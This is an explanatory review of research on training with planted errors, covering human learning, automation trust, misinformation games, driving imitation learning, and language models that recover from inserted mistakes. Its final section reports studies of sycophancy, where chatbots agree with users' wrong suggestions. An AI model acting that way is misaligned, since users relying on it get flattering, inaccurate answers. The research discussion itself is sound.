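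The students tended to believe what they read. They judged 76% of the true statements correctly, but only 56% of the false ones. Seeing the false statement before reading the passage may have done less harm because the passage then supplied the correct fact, or because students are more careful about what they believe when they have not yet read about a subject.

People can even lose a correct answer after seeing a false one. In two of Metcalfe and Eich's experiments, students who answered correctly and then saw their answer confirmed gave it again at the end 99% and 95% of the time. When they saw a false answer instead, they gave the correct one again only 69% and 87% of the time, although the final question asked for the true answer.

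### When it is better to prevent errors

Therapists who work with memory-impaired patients often use *errorless learning*, in which they give enough cues and help that the patient hardly ever has to guess. Herbert Terrace developed the technique in experiments with pigeons in the 1960s.

*Memory rehabilitation*, a 2022 review, describes how Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson tested learning without guessing on people with severe memory impairments, healthy older adults and healthy young adults. Everyone learned words from their first letters. In one condition, the learner saw "BR" and guessed before hearing the word. In the other, the experimenter said "BREAD" immediately. Avoiding guesses helped the people with memory impairments most.

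The usual explanation is that healthy people remember that their wrong guess was wrong. According to *Designing Serious Computer Games for People With Moderate and Advanced Dementia*, a patient with dementia may remember the error but not that it was an error. *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* adds a possible mechanism. Connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons fire together, so giving an answer, right or wrong, makes the same answer more likely next time. Wu and colleagues masked the wrong lines in their training examples for a similar reason.

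Several studies have found that patients with various cognitive impairments perform tasks better after errorless learning, but some of the evidence is limited. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* lists only four studies of errorless learning for Korsakoff's, a severe memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, and their quality is mixed. In one, a single patient learned to enter information into an electronic memory aid, and did better with errorless learning than with trial and error.

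### Marking, correcting and explaining the error

*Wrong answers, right learning*, from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarizes a review of 40 studies of wrong examples. The benefit depended on how much learners already knew, how complex the task was, and what prompts and feedback came with the error. Experiments on memory show more clearly how much the feedback matters.

In their last experiment, Metcalfe and Eich told students which answers were false and what the correct ones were, but still had them memorize the false answers. When finally asked for the correct answers, these students gave them 99% of the time. After answering a question correctly, they could also recall the false answer 56% of the time, so they had learned false answers without coming to believe them.

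Telling students only that a statement is false does not always stop them from repeating it later. James and Storm repeated their experiment with a new group of students and told them after each statement whether it was true or false. Students who judged false statements after reading still gave the false answer 15% of the time. In a third experiment, the feedback also included the correct fact ("Joan took a vow of chastity"), and the figure fell to 4%, compared with 2% for facts that had not been in the test.

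Giving students the correct fact also helped them learn from the false statements. In the first two experiments, students recalled only about four percentage points more of the facts they had met in false form than of the untested facts. In the third, they recalled 74% of the facts they had met in false form, compared with 52% of the untested facts and 72% of those they had met in true form. The three experiments used different students, so the comparison between them is not randomized, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects of multiple-choice testing* (Butler and Roediger, 2008) also found that feedback helped students remember more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

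It is less clear how much pupils gain from explaining an error. Alemdag and colleagues found that wrong examples taught more when pupils had to explain the error or received an explanation of it. But for worked examples in general, Barbieri and colleagues found smaller effects when lessons asked pupils to explain the solutions. Perhaps a correct solution often makes sense without discussion, so explaining it mainly takes up time. But a pupil who can't say why a solution is wrong has learned only that one answer is incorrect, and may use the same faulty reasoning in the next problem.

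Wu and colleagues' multiplication examples correct each planted error but don't explain what went wrong.

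## When planted failures make people too suspicious

Practice on planted mistakes can teach people to doubt things that are correct. The danger is greatest when a source is usually right, because most doubts about it are then mistaken. For example, pilots who have never seen an autopilot fail may stop checking it, so a trainer may make it fail on purpose. The staged failure should reduce what Parasuraman and Riley called *misuse* in 1997, which is relying too much on automation, without causing *disuse*, which is relying too little on it.

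### Staged failures of an automated aid

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied staged failures using a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within safe limits. When a part such as a valve breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, but each reading disappears after ten seconds, and the operator has other small tasks to do at the same time.

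The diagnostic aid can fail by raising no alarm when something breaks, or by raising an alarm and naming the wrong fault. The Berlin group first studied wrong diagnoses. Some of their 24 participants were given wrong diagnoses in training, while the rest were only told that the aid might fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the gauges any more often while the aid reported no fault (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). Some misuse also remained after the training, as 21% of the participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*).

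In 2008, Bahner and colleagues planted missed alarms instead. They warned 24 engineering students that the aid could fail, and later excluded one who had not followed the instructions. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave them feedback so they would know. For the others, the aid worked perfectly. In the test, the aid handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, missed two and misdiagnosed the last one.

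The students who had experienced missed alarms clicked on 19 readings a minute while the aid reported no fault, compared with 14 in the other group. When the aid missed a fault for the first time in the test, 18% of them failed to notice it in time, compared with 80% of the others. But the training didn't change how the students treated diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of all the students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end.

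The advantage on missed alarms didn't last long either. The second time the aid missed a fault, only 22% of the students without failure training overlooked it, so they had apparently learned the same lesson from a single failure during the test. The training mainly protected people against the first failure, which may be the most important one in a real control room.

In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that always worked, one that named the wrong faults, or one that missed faults. In a test a week later, everyone encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the aid could overlook a fault, but their training had given them no reason to doubt its diagnoses.

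People in these experiments therefore learned to watch for the particular failure that the trainer had planted, and did not start to distrust everything the aid did. However, planting one kind of error may not prepare people for others. Bahner and colleagues recommend staging a failure of every function that the equipment performs.

### What the extra checking costs

These experiments provide less evidence about whether people became too careful. Bahner and colleagues counted clicks when nothing was wrong and treated more clicks as an improvement. They didn't report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, or whether the extra checking made them worse at their other tasks. The score for checking a diagnosis was the share of relevant readings a person opened, so it couldn't show whether someone checked too much. The experiment with 45 people did measure trust in the aid. The three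 kinds of training led to different levels of trust, but the differences disappeared during the test.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, provides better evidence on the downsides. In this 2010 experiment, 88 engineering students used the aid, and half got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving every student a later wrong diagnosis. Only 2 of the 44 students with an early failure accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 without one.

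Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, an early planted failure changed behaviour only a little, and mostly for the better. Those who experienced it opened 97% of the readings they needed to check the diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide. However, the failure sharply lowered their trust in the aid. Trust recovered slowly as the aid went on working, but it never reached the level of the group without an early failure.

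If people had stopped using the aid, they would probably have diagnosed faults less accurately. In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared 42 people who had an aid with 14 who diagnosed faults on their own. Those with the aid identified almost all the faults correctly, while those without it identified about 91%.

The same experiment shows that people can check everything they need to and still miss an error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 people accepted it, although 13 of the 14 people working without the aid diagnosed that fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They had spent less time on each reading than the people who noticed the error, and Manzey and colleagues think some of them looked without taking in what they saw. A planted failure would not help them if it only made them open more readings.

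*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that training cannot prevent people from relying too much on decision aids. The Berlin experiments suggest that training can make such errors rarer, at least for a while and for the kind of failure people have practised.

### Games that teach people to spot fake news

General suspicion is easier to measure in research on misinformation, because researchers can ask people to judge true reports as well as false ones. Much of this research concerns Bad News, a free online game in which players run a fake news site and try to win followers with six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who developed the game, compare it to a vaccine because a weak dose of manipulation should help people resist stronger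 doses later.

After playing, people rate false posts as less reliable. They may have become better at recognizing falsehoods, or they may now doubt everything. One early experiment could hardly distinguish these explanations, because participants rated 18 false posts and only 3 true ones.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. It used two measures from signal detection theory. The discrimination score is roughly the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgement. The doubt score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a stronger tendency to call news false, whether or not it is false. Some of the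 results follow.

| Group | People | Discrimination, before and after | Doubt, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played Bad News | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Comparison group for Bad News | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Played Go Viral! | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Comparison group for Go Viral! | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |
| Played Bad News online, no comparison group | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |

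In each experiment, players became more inclined to call news false. They got only slightly better at telling true news from false, and where there was a comparison group, that group improved almost as much. The large online study found a small improvement that was not due to chance. But players rated the same five items before and after the game, only two of them true, so the result may depend on those particular items.

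The result was even clearer in replications by other researchers, reported in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023). Four student teams tested 353 students, this time with 8 true posts and 24 false ones. All four found that the game lowered belief in false posts. Across the teams, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false posts and 0.51 for true ones, and the students were no better at telling the two apart.

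The designers responded partly by changing the game. Working with Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, they added a short exercise at the end. In one version, players rated true and false headlines, then learned whether each rating was right and which manipulation technique, if any, the headline used. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024) reports two experiments with 512 people in total. A week later, those who got feedback were better at judging both true and false posts than those who had only played the game.

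The researchers then added similar exercises to Bad News and another game, Harmony Square. Players again became better at telling true from false, mainly because they judged real news more accurately. These later comparisons were not randomized, since the groups had played at different times. Still, the exercises plausibly caused the improvement. In the original game, players mostly make fake news and get little practice at recognizing true reports. With the exercises, they find out when they have doubted something without good reason.

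Van der Linden also contributed to a more direct reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and neither made people more inclined to call news false. This is much more evidence than the five papers provide, and it suggests that such training is unlikely to cause general distrust on average. But it doesn't show that every version is safe, and the four student replications still need an explanation. A recent review, *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, notes that researchers disagree about whether the games improve judgement or spread doubt.

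### Warnings without practice

Messages about misinformation can make people doubt true claims, even without any practice. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Six groups saw social media posts containing fact checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, with two versions of each. These groups and a comparison group then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

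In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false claims. The sixth, a set of tips for spotting biased news, reduced belief in true claims, as did three of the others. In Poland, four versions made people more sceptical of true claims, while only the fact checks clearly reduced belief in false ones. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant. Only the American fact checks made people better at telling true claims from false ones, and news coverage of misinformation without context made Polish participants worse at it.

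The effects were small, and in the United States all of them, including the useful ones, had disappeared a week later. The ordinary tips for spotting fake news, which are the closest of the six interventions to training, did not significantly increase doubts about true claims in either country. But Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. A small increase in general doubt could therefore do more harm than an equal decrease in false beliefs does good.

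### Fake weapons in X-ray images

Airport screeners can work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was fake, and one who misses it gets a message too. The planted threats give screeners practice and show their supervisors how many they miss. They also make threats more common, which affects how screeners judge all the other bags.

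In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and other researchers later found that newly trained American airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

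In further experiments with simulated baggage, Wolfe's team found that making weapons rare made people less willing to report one but did not change their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones. In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert put a weapon in 98% of the bags, and false alarms went up. They also raised and lowered the share of bags with weapons over the course of 1,000 images. People's willingness to report a weapon rose and fell with that share, but their ability to tell the bags apart again stayed the same.

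Planting more threats should therefore lead to fewer misses and more false alarms. Suppose screeners wrongly flag 3% of 10,000 harmless bags a day. If planting threats more often raises that to 5%, staff must search 200 more bags by hand each day. An airport may think this is worth it, since missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily. The same trade is less attractive for an operator whose aid is almost always right, or for someone reading the news.

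Trainers can also put most of the planted threats in short practice sessions, separate from ordinary work. In an experiment published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice in which weapons were common and every answer got feedback. Between bursts, people searched long series of bags in which weapons were rare, without feedback. They kept the lower threshold for reporting a weapon that they had used in practice, and missed fewer weapons than people usually do when weapons are rare.

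The mix of true and false items also matters in experiments on news. In Graham and colleagues' replications, three-quarters of the posts were false, and the students tended to call posts false even before playing any game. The researchers note that this tendency may have been justified. Given 24 false posts and 8 true ones, a student who rejects 75% of false posts and 25% of true ones would correctly reject 18 and wrongly reject 2. In a news feed with 4 false posts and 96 true ones, the same student would correctly reject 3 and wrongly reject 24.

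## Training models to imitate corrections of inserted errors

Wu and colleagues took the idea of inserting errors into training examples from engineers who build self-driving cars and robots. The car that drifted onto the lane boundary had learned to drive by *imitation learning*, the simplest method. Engineers record what a human driver sees and does, then train the program to predict the driver's steering from the camera images. When the program steers slightly wrong, the car reaches positions that are rare in the recordings, where the program steers worse and takes the car further off course.

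In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), researchers repeatedly took over a simulated car's steering for 0.3 seconds and turned it sharply to one side. A program trained only by imitation failed to recover from the second disturbance and hit the guardrail. The researchers say that, in their experience, ten times as much recorded driving does not solve the problem.

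### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much damage such drift can do. Suppose a task has T steps, and the program chooses differently from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert gets into. If each step costs at most one point, the program's total cost J has an upper limit:

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

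The extra loss can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps, T. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple argument for this. If the program errs with probability ε at each step, it makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it never recovers, so it loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected loss, summed over every t, is about T²ε/2 when errors are rare.

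With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, such a program gets 0.055 steps wrong on average in a 10-step task, but 4.9 in a 100-step task. If it recovered immediately from every error, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy in which the program drives, an expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action, and the engineers add these cases to the training data and repeat. The program then does worse than the expert by roughly uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the program's own situations, and u is the most harm one error can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If errors are easy to undo, u is small and the gap grows only in proportion to T.

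The T² formula describes the worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that imitation alone can also keep the growth proportional to T. Their proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the program can copy the expert exactly, that it applies what it has learned at every step, and that it is trained with the kind of scoring normally used for language models. In their small experiments with text generation, the length of the text made little difference. So a language model trained only on flawless solutions need not drift as badly as the formula allows, although it may still be unable to recover from its errors.

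### Teaching a car to steer back

For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), researchers disturbed the steering while a human drove, so the car drifted and the driver had to correct it. The program learned from the driver's corrections but not from the disturbances.

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) edited recorded routes. It moved the middle of a route up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car up to 60 degrees and drew a smooth path back. These edited examples counted a tenth as much as real ones in training, because the program might otherwise have learned the bad driving too.

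*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes a newer system from comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software. To shift the camera view, a program estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image and redraws the scene as it would look from further left or right. In another version, the images come from a *world model*, a program that generates realistic video. A separate planning program is given the position the car should reach a few seconds later and works out the steering needed to get there. The driving program learns to copy this steering without being given that future position.

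In simulated tests, a program trained only on recordings settled into a good lane position in 5 of 24 situations. The programs trained with either kind of simulator did so in all 24. Yet the program trained on recordings was slightly better at predicting what human drivers had done, so it would have ranked first in a test on recorded driving.

Wu and colleagues describe the camera shifts as random. In Goff and colleagues' system, however, the program itself steers the simulated car during training, so it mostly practises recovering from its own errors. The system therefore supports planting errors less than it first appears to, and the older methods are closer precedents.

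Goff and colleagues also found that planted situations can contain clues that real ones lack. The further they shifted the camera, the more distorted the redrawn image became, and the driving program could use the distortion to work out how to steer. They reduced the problem by limiting how much information about each image reached the part of the program that steers.

### Inserted errors in multiplication and Sudoku

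Wu and colleagues tried the same approach on three small language models, Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. Each has between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the models behind current chatbots. For each task, the researchers trained one version of each model only on correct solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors at random places.

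Their example comes from multiplying 1,234 by 5,678 and gives the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 as 106,252. The full solution has four lines that each multiply 1,234 by one digit and three that add up the results. The planted error is a wrong carry. The leftmost column should come to 9, an 8 plus a carried 1, but the error-planting program changed the 9 to a 10. The model learned to write the announcement and correction that follow, but not the wrong line.

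Half of the errors planted in additions were carrying errors like this one. The rest changed one or two digits or added a random number to the result. The researchers chose these types of error by looking at the mistakes that models trained on clean solutions made.

The Sudoku puzzles had a four-by-four grid, and the model could solve them by repeatedly finding a cell with only one possible number. Half of the planted errors were illegal moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number.

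The researchers then gave each model 1,000 new problems. On multiplication, training with planted errors improved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama improved by about 10 points and Gemma did not improve. Some of these comparisons left little room for a benefit, because after ordinary training Qwen already solved 92% of the multiplications, while Llama solved 2% and had hardly learned to multiply.

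To see whether the models could recover, the researchers took flawed solutions, cut them off right after the first error and let the models continue. Some of the errors were planted, and others were natural errors made by the sister model trained on clean solutions. A model passed the recognition test if its next line was the announcement.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
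|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Even the best case, multiplication, looks worse when measured by how often the model corrects its errors. Qwen corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. In Wu and colleagues' own figures, out of 100 natural errors, Qwen announced but did not correct about 38, and it repeated at most about 15. This suggests they go too far in writing that a model that announces a mistake without correcting it almost always repeats the original.

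### Why the practice did not carry over

People in the Berlin experiments who had practised with missed alarms still accepted wrong diagnoses, which are a different kind of failure. In the multiplication experiments, the planted errors were often identical to the natural ones. For each model, the researchers took 100 flawed multiplications and used the error-planting program to generate 10,000 wrong versions of the line where the model had gone wrong. These included the model's actual error in 95% of cases for Qwen, 96% for Llama and 99% for Gemma.

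This check covered only multiplication, so we cannot learn much from it about Qwen's fall from 94% to 8% in Sudoku. Gemma's multiplication results are more puzzling, because the program could produce 99% of Gemma's natural errors, yet Gemma recognized only 20% of them.

Part of the answer is that an error can easily appear once in 10,000 attempts and still be very rare. An error that the program produces 3 times in 10,000 would pass about 95% of the time, but a model would hardly ever see it in training. Wu and colleagues therefore also estimated the probability that the program would produce each natural error exactly. This probability was above 15% for about 70% of Qwen's errors, but for only about 30% of Gemma's. Qwen also recognized far more natural errors, which supports their view that planted errors must match natural ones closely. However, Qwen was a specialized mathematics model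 and may have recognized more errors for that reason.

They also considered whether checking was too hard. Checking a line of multiplication takes about as much work as calculating it, whereas checking a Sudoku move against the rules is easier than finding one. If difficult checking were the main obstacle, models should recognize natural errors more easily in Sudoku. Accuracy improved more in Sudoku for two of the models, but Qwen recognized only 8% of natural errors there, compared with 78% in multiplication. So difficult checking cannot be the main explanation.

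A more likely explanation is that planted and natural errors can involve the same wrong number but occur in very different kinds of lines. The researchers planted errors in random lines, most of which a competent model would have got right. The model would almost never write the wrong number there itself, and this alone may be enough for it to detect the error, as with the distorted images in the driving simulator. A natural error occurs in a line where the sister model rated the wrong number as likely. The model being tested started from the same base model and probably has many of the same weaknesses, so it is less likely to detect the error and is likely to repeat it when it tries again.

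Wu and colleagues did not test this directly, but some of their other results fit it. They made the models choose words more randomly, which should help if the right answer is a close second, but this had little effect on how many errors the models corrected. Giving more weight to the announcement and correction during training did not help Qwen with multiplication either.

Recent work on models without this special training also finds that they rarely recover in the middle of an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changed one step of a correct solution and made models continue from there. They fixed the error in 27% of cases. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) attributes most such failures in four open models to not noticing the error. But even when shown where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so better detection would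 be only a partial fix.

Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain why reinforcement learning, in which models practise on their own errors, has worked better. But they did not train any models that way, so the comparison depends on other people's experiments.

### Errors in the original training data

An earlier study, released in 2024, had much better results with inserted errors. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. They put the errors into *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, instead of adding them later.

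A typical problem describes how many backpacks there are in various classrooms. Some numbers are given, and others are defined in terms of other quantities, for example as "12 more than the sum of" two of them. The solution calculates the quantities one at a time. The researchers kept the arithmetic simple, so the main difficulty is choosing the right order. The most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out everything it depends on.

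The planted errors imitated this mistake. Before a correct step, the researchers inserted the name of a quantity that the model could not calculate yet, followed by a special marker that meant "go back". In some of the training data, each step had a 50% chance of having such an error before it.

The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations and were tested on longer ones. The longer account, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), also covers fake mistakes and later fine-tuning. The table shows some results for 23-operation problems in the version of the test where the question comes last.

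| Training | Chance of an inserted error before each step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without errors | 0% | 78% |
| Pretraining with real mistakes | 5% | 84% |
| Pretraining with real mistakes | 20% | 92% |
| Pretraining with real mistakes | 50% | 94% |
| Pretraining with fake mistakes | 20% | 91% |
| Pretraining with fake mistakes | 50% | 61% |
| Error-free pretraining, then small fine-tuning | 20% | 63% |
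| Error-free pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 20% | 88% |

All the models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so the data with more errors contained fewer problems. The models trained on more errors still did better, as long as the mistakes were real.

Training on such data mostly didn't teach models to make mistakes. Even if one step in five has an error before it, a correct step remains the most likely continuation, and the models usually wrote the most likely one. At that rate they retried a step less than 0.3 times per problem on average, compared with two to four times at a rate of 50%. Masking the errors, as Wu and colleagues did, reduced retries at the 50% rate but made little difference to accuracy.

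The fake mistakes take much less work to produce. A program picks a quantity from later in the correct solution, inserts its name too early and adds the marker, all without having to understand the problem. But some of these quantities could already have been calculated at that point, so the program sometimes marks a correct step as a mistake. At a rate of 20%, this did little harm. At 50%, accuracy fell well below that of the model that had seen no errors at all, probably because the model had learned to reject too many good steps.

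Ye and colleagues also found that a model pretrained on data without errors already contains information about its mistakes. They trained a simple detector to read the model's internal activity and predict whether the quantity it had just named could be calculated yet. The detector was right 99% of the time but caught only about 60% of the model's mistakes. Using such detectors to make the model redo suspicious steps raised its accuracy only from 78% to 80%. With a perfect detector and up to ten retries, accuracy rose to about 85%, still well below the 94% from pretraining with errors.

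### Why one study succeeded and the other did not

The most obvious difference is when the models saw the errors. Ye and colleagues conclude that trainers should put corrections into pretraining rather than leave them for fine-tuning. They base this on LoRA, a popular method that saves compute by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. The smallest version lowered accuracy from 78% to 63%, and larger versions at best roughly matched the original. But fine-tuning the whole model on as much text as it had seen in pretraining raised accuracy to 88%, so enough fine-tuning can teach a model to correct errors. Wu and colleagues used a fairly short run of 10,000 training steps, with four solutions in each.

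They also planted fewer errors. One solution in five contained errors, with an average of two and a half each, and a multiplication takes seven lines, so there was about one error for every 14 lines. When Ye and colleagues inserted errors at 5% of steps, accuracy rose by 6 points in one version of their test and by less than one point in the other. The improvement in multiplication, under 5 points, is not very different from those results. More errors might have raised accuracy further, but too little practice does not explain why Gemma recognized 83% of planted errors and only 20% of natural ones.

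The errors also differed in kind. In Ye and colleagues' problems, the planted error and the most common natural error are both a step taken too early. The model only has to choose a different step, and the mistake leaves no wrong number in the context. In multiplication, the wrong total stays in the context, and the model has to repeat a calculation it may not be able to do.

Finally, the studies measured different things. Ye and colleagues measured final accuracy and counted retries, but they did not test how often a model recovered from a particular natural error. Their models may have improved partly because they made fewer mistakes. Each inserted error is a step the model should not take yet, and seeing it could teach the model to avoid that step. The success of the fake mistakes supports this explanation, since they mainly teach the model not to skip ahead. If so, the rise from 78% to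 94% shows that planted errors can improve reasoning, but not how much of the improvement comes from recovery.

### Teaching a model to prefer the correct step

In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) planted errors with the stated aim of preventing mistakes. They estimated that about three-quarters of the mistakes in Qwen2-7B's mathematics solutions were small slips, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term. To reduce these, they used preference training on pairs of steps that differed by only about ten words or symbols.

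The method starts with a correct solution the model wrote. The researchers ask the same model to put an error in one step by replacing, swapping or deleting something. They then pair the correct step with the wrong one, both following the same correct beginning, and mark the correct one as better. The model never has to continue after the error, so it gets no practice in recovering from one.

Wu and colleagues had less success when they asked language models to write errors. The models often flagged the mistake in their output, or made one that looked unnatural. Xu and colleagues needed only a small change to a single step, and in mathematics almost any change makes a step wrong.

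Pairs this similar cause a problem for DPO, which rewards a widening gap between the two versions even if both become less likely. Suppose the probability of the correct step falls from 50% to 40%, and that of the spoiled step falls from 20% to 5%. The correct step is now eight times as likely as the spoiled one, up from two and a half times, so DPO rewards the change even though the model has become less likely to write the correct step. Xu and colleagues added a term that pushes the probability of the correct step back up whenever it drops below its starting value.

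The researchers combined the planted pairs with ordinary pairs, each containing a complete correct solution and a complete wrong one that the model had written. On MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students, this raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 52.2% to 59.9%. Ordinary pairs alone raised it to 58.2%, and planted pairs alone to 58.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from preference training in general, and adding planted pairs to the ordinary ones contributed 1.7 points. Llama 3.1 8B started at 48.3% and reached 49.9% with ordinary pairs and 51.0% with both kinds.

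Qwen did best with one planted pair per problem and got worse with more, while Llama did best with three, perhaps because Llama's solutions have more steps. A mixture of error types worked better than a set dominated by one type.

The planted pairs seemed to reduce the errors they targeted. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the first mistake in each wrong solution, which it did correctly in 46 of the 50 cases they checked by hand. Wrong substitutions and missing terms became less common with the planted pairs, but not with ordinary preference training alone. Misunderstandings of the problem became more common with both methods.

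The gains transferred somewhat to other subjects, although the training contained only mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Qwen rose from 43.9% to 47.5%, compared with 45.1% after ordinary preference training. Llama rose from 60.3% to 67.6%, compared with 65.2%. The larger 70- and 72-billion-parameter versions gained only about one point on MATH, and neither solved any more of the 30 problems from a difficult 2024 competition. Xu and colleagues think the models failed those problems for reasons other than small slips.

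## Reinforcement learning with wrong answers planted in the conversation

Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on conversations that already contained a planted wrong answer. The models wrote their own answers and earned a reward for each correct one. Nobody had to write the recovery, whereas supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write both the mistake and the recovery.

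Before training anything, Nam and colleagues measured how much harm a wrong answer in the conversation does. Either the user suggests the wrong answer ("I think the correct answer is ..."), or it appears as the assistant's own earlier answer. They call the effect *pigeonholing*, because the model settles on the answer it has already read and stops considering others.

### Strong models also follow wrong answers

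The first test used 43 problems about the positions and intersections of simple shapes. Each model tried each problem 50 times. The planted error was that model's most common wrong answer to the problem, or a random whole number up to 100 if the model solved it every time.

| Model | Nothing planted | Two wrong earlier answers | Wrong user suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
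| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |

Nam and colleagues summarize these results as average relative drops of 37% after wrong earlier answers and 39% after wrong suggestions. For example, Gemini's fall from 64.9% to 38.1% is a relative drop of 41%, or 27 percentage points. In percentage points, the average drops are about 20 and 22.

The models also varied widely around these averages. After two wrong earlier answers, GPT-4.1 lost 29 points and Sonnet only 5. Part of this difference may come from the planted errors. Sonnet solved more of the problems to begin with, so it probably received more random numbers, which may be easier to dismiss than the wrong answer a model gives most often.

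For the coding tests, the researchers gave each model 50 programming problems that it had failed on its first try. Five wrong earlier solutions lowered the success rate by 36% in relative terms, and a wrong solution from the user lowered it by 45%. Because each model had already failed these problems, the figures show how hard it is for a model to get past a failure, rather than how much a wrong suggestion harms its programming in general.

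*Sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, can't fully explain such results, though it is a common explanation. Nam and colleagues also asked the models to say yes or no to 56 controversial claims, for example that employers should be allowed to track their staff. The models followed opinions planted as their own more than they followed the user's. With nothing planted, they gave their less common answer less than 5% of the time. This rose to 18% when the user strongly supported that answer, and to 28% when the conversation showed the model itself giving it twice.

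Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested the same explanation on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. A wrong suggestion from the user had about the same effect in both cases, so the models were probably treating the suggestion as evidence rather than trying to please anyone.

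Models also follow correct answers. Nam and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an odd but working solution to a puzzle about swapping three cards. The solution listed the result for every possible order. Sonnet used this approach in none of 50 attempts before seeing it and in all 50 afterwards. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in longer conversations. GPT-4o rated how closely a model's final answer followed its previous one, and the ratings were almost the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. A model that followed earlier answers less, whether they were right or wrong, would therefore lose some useful help.

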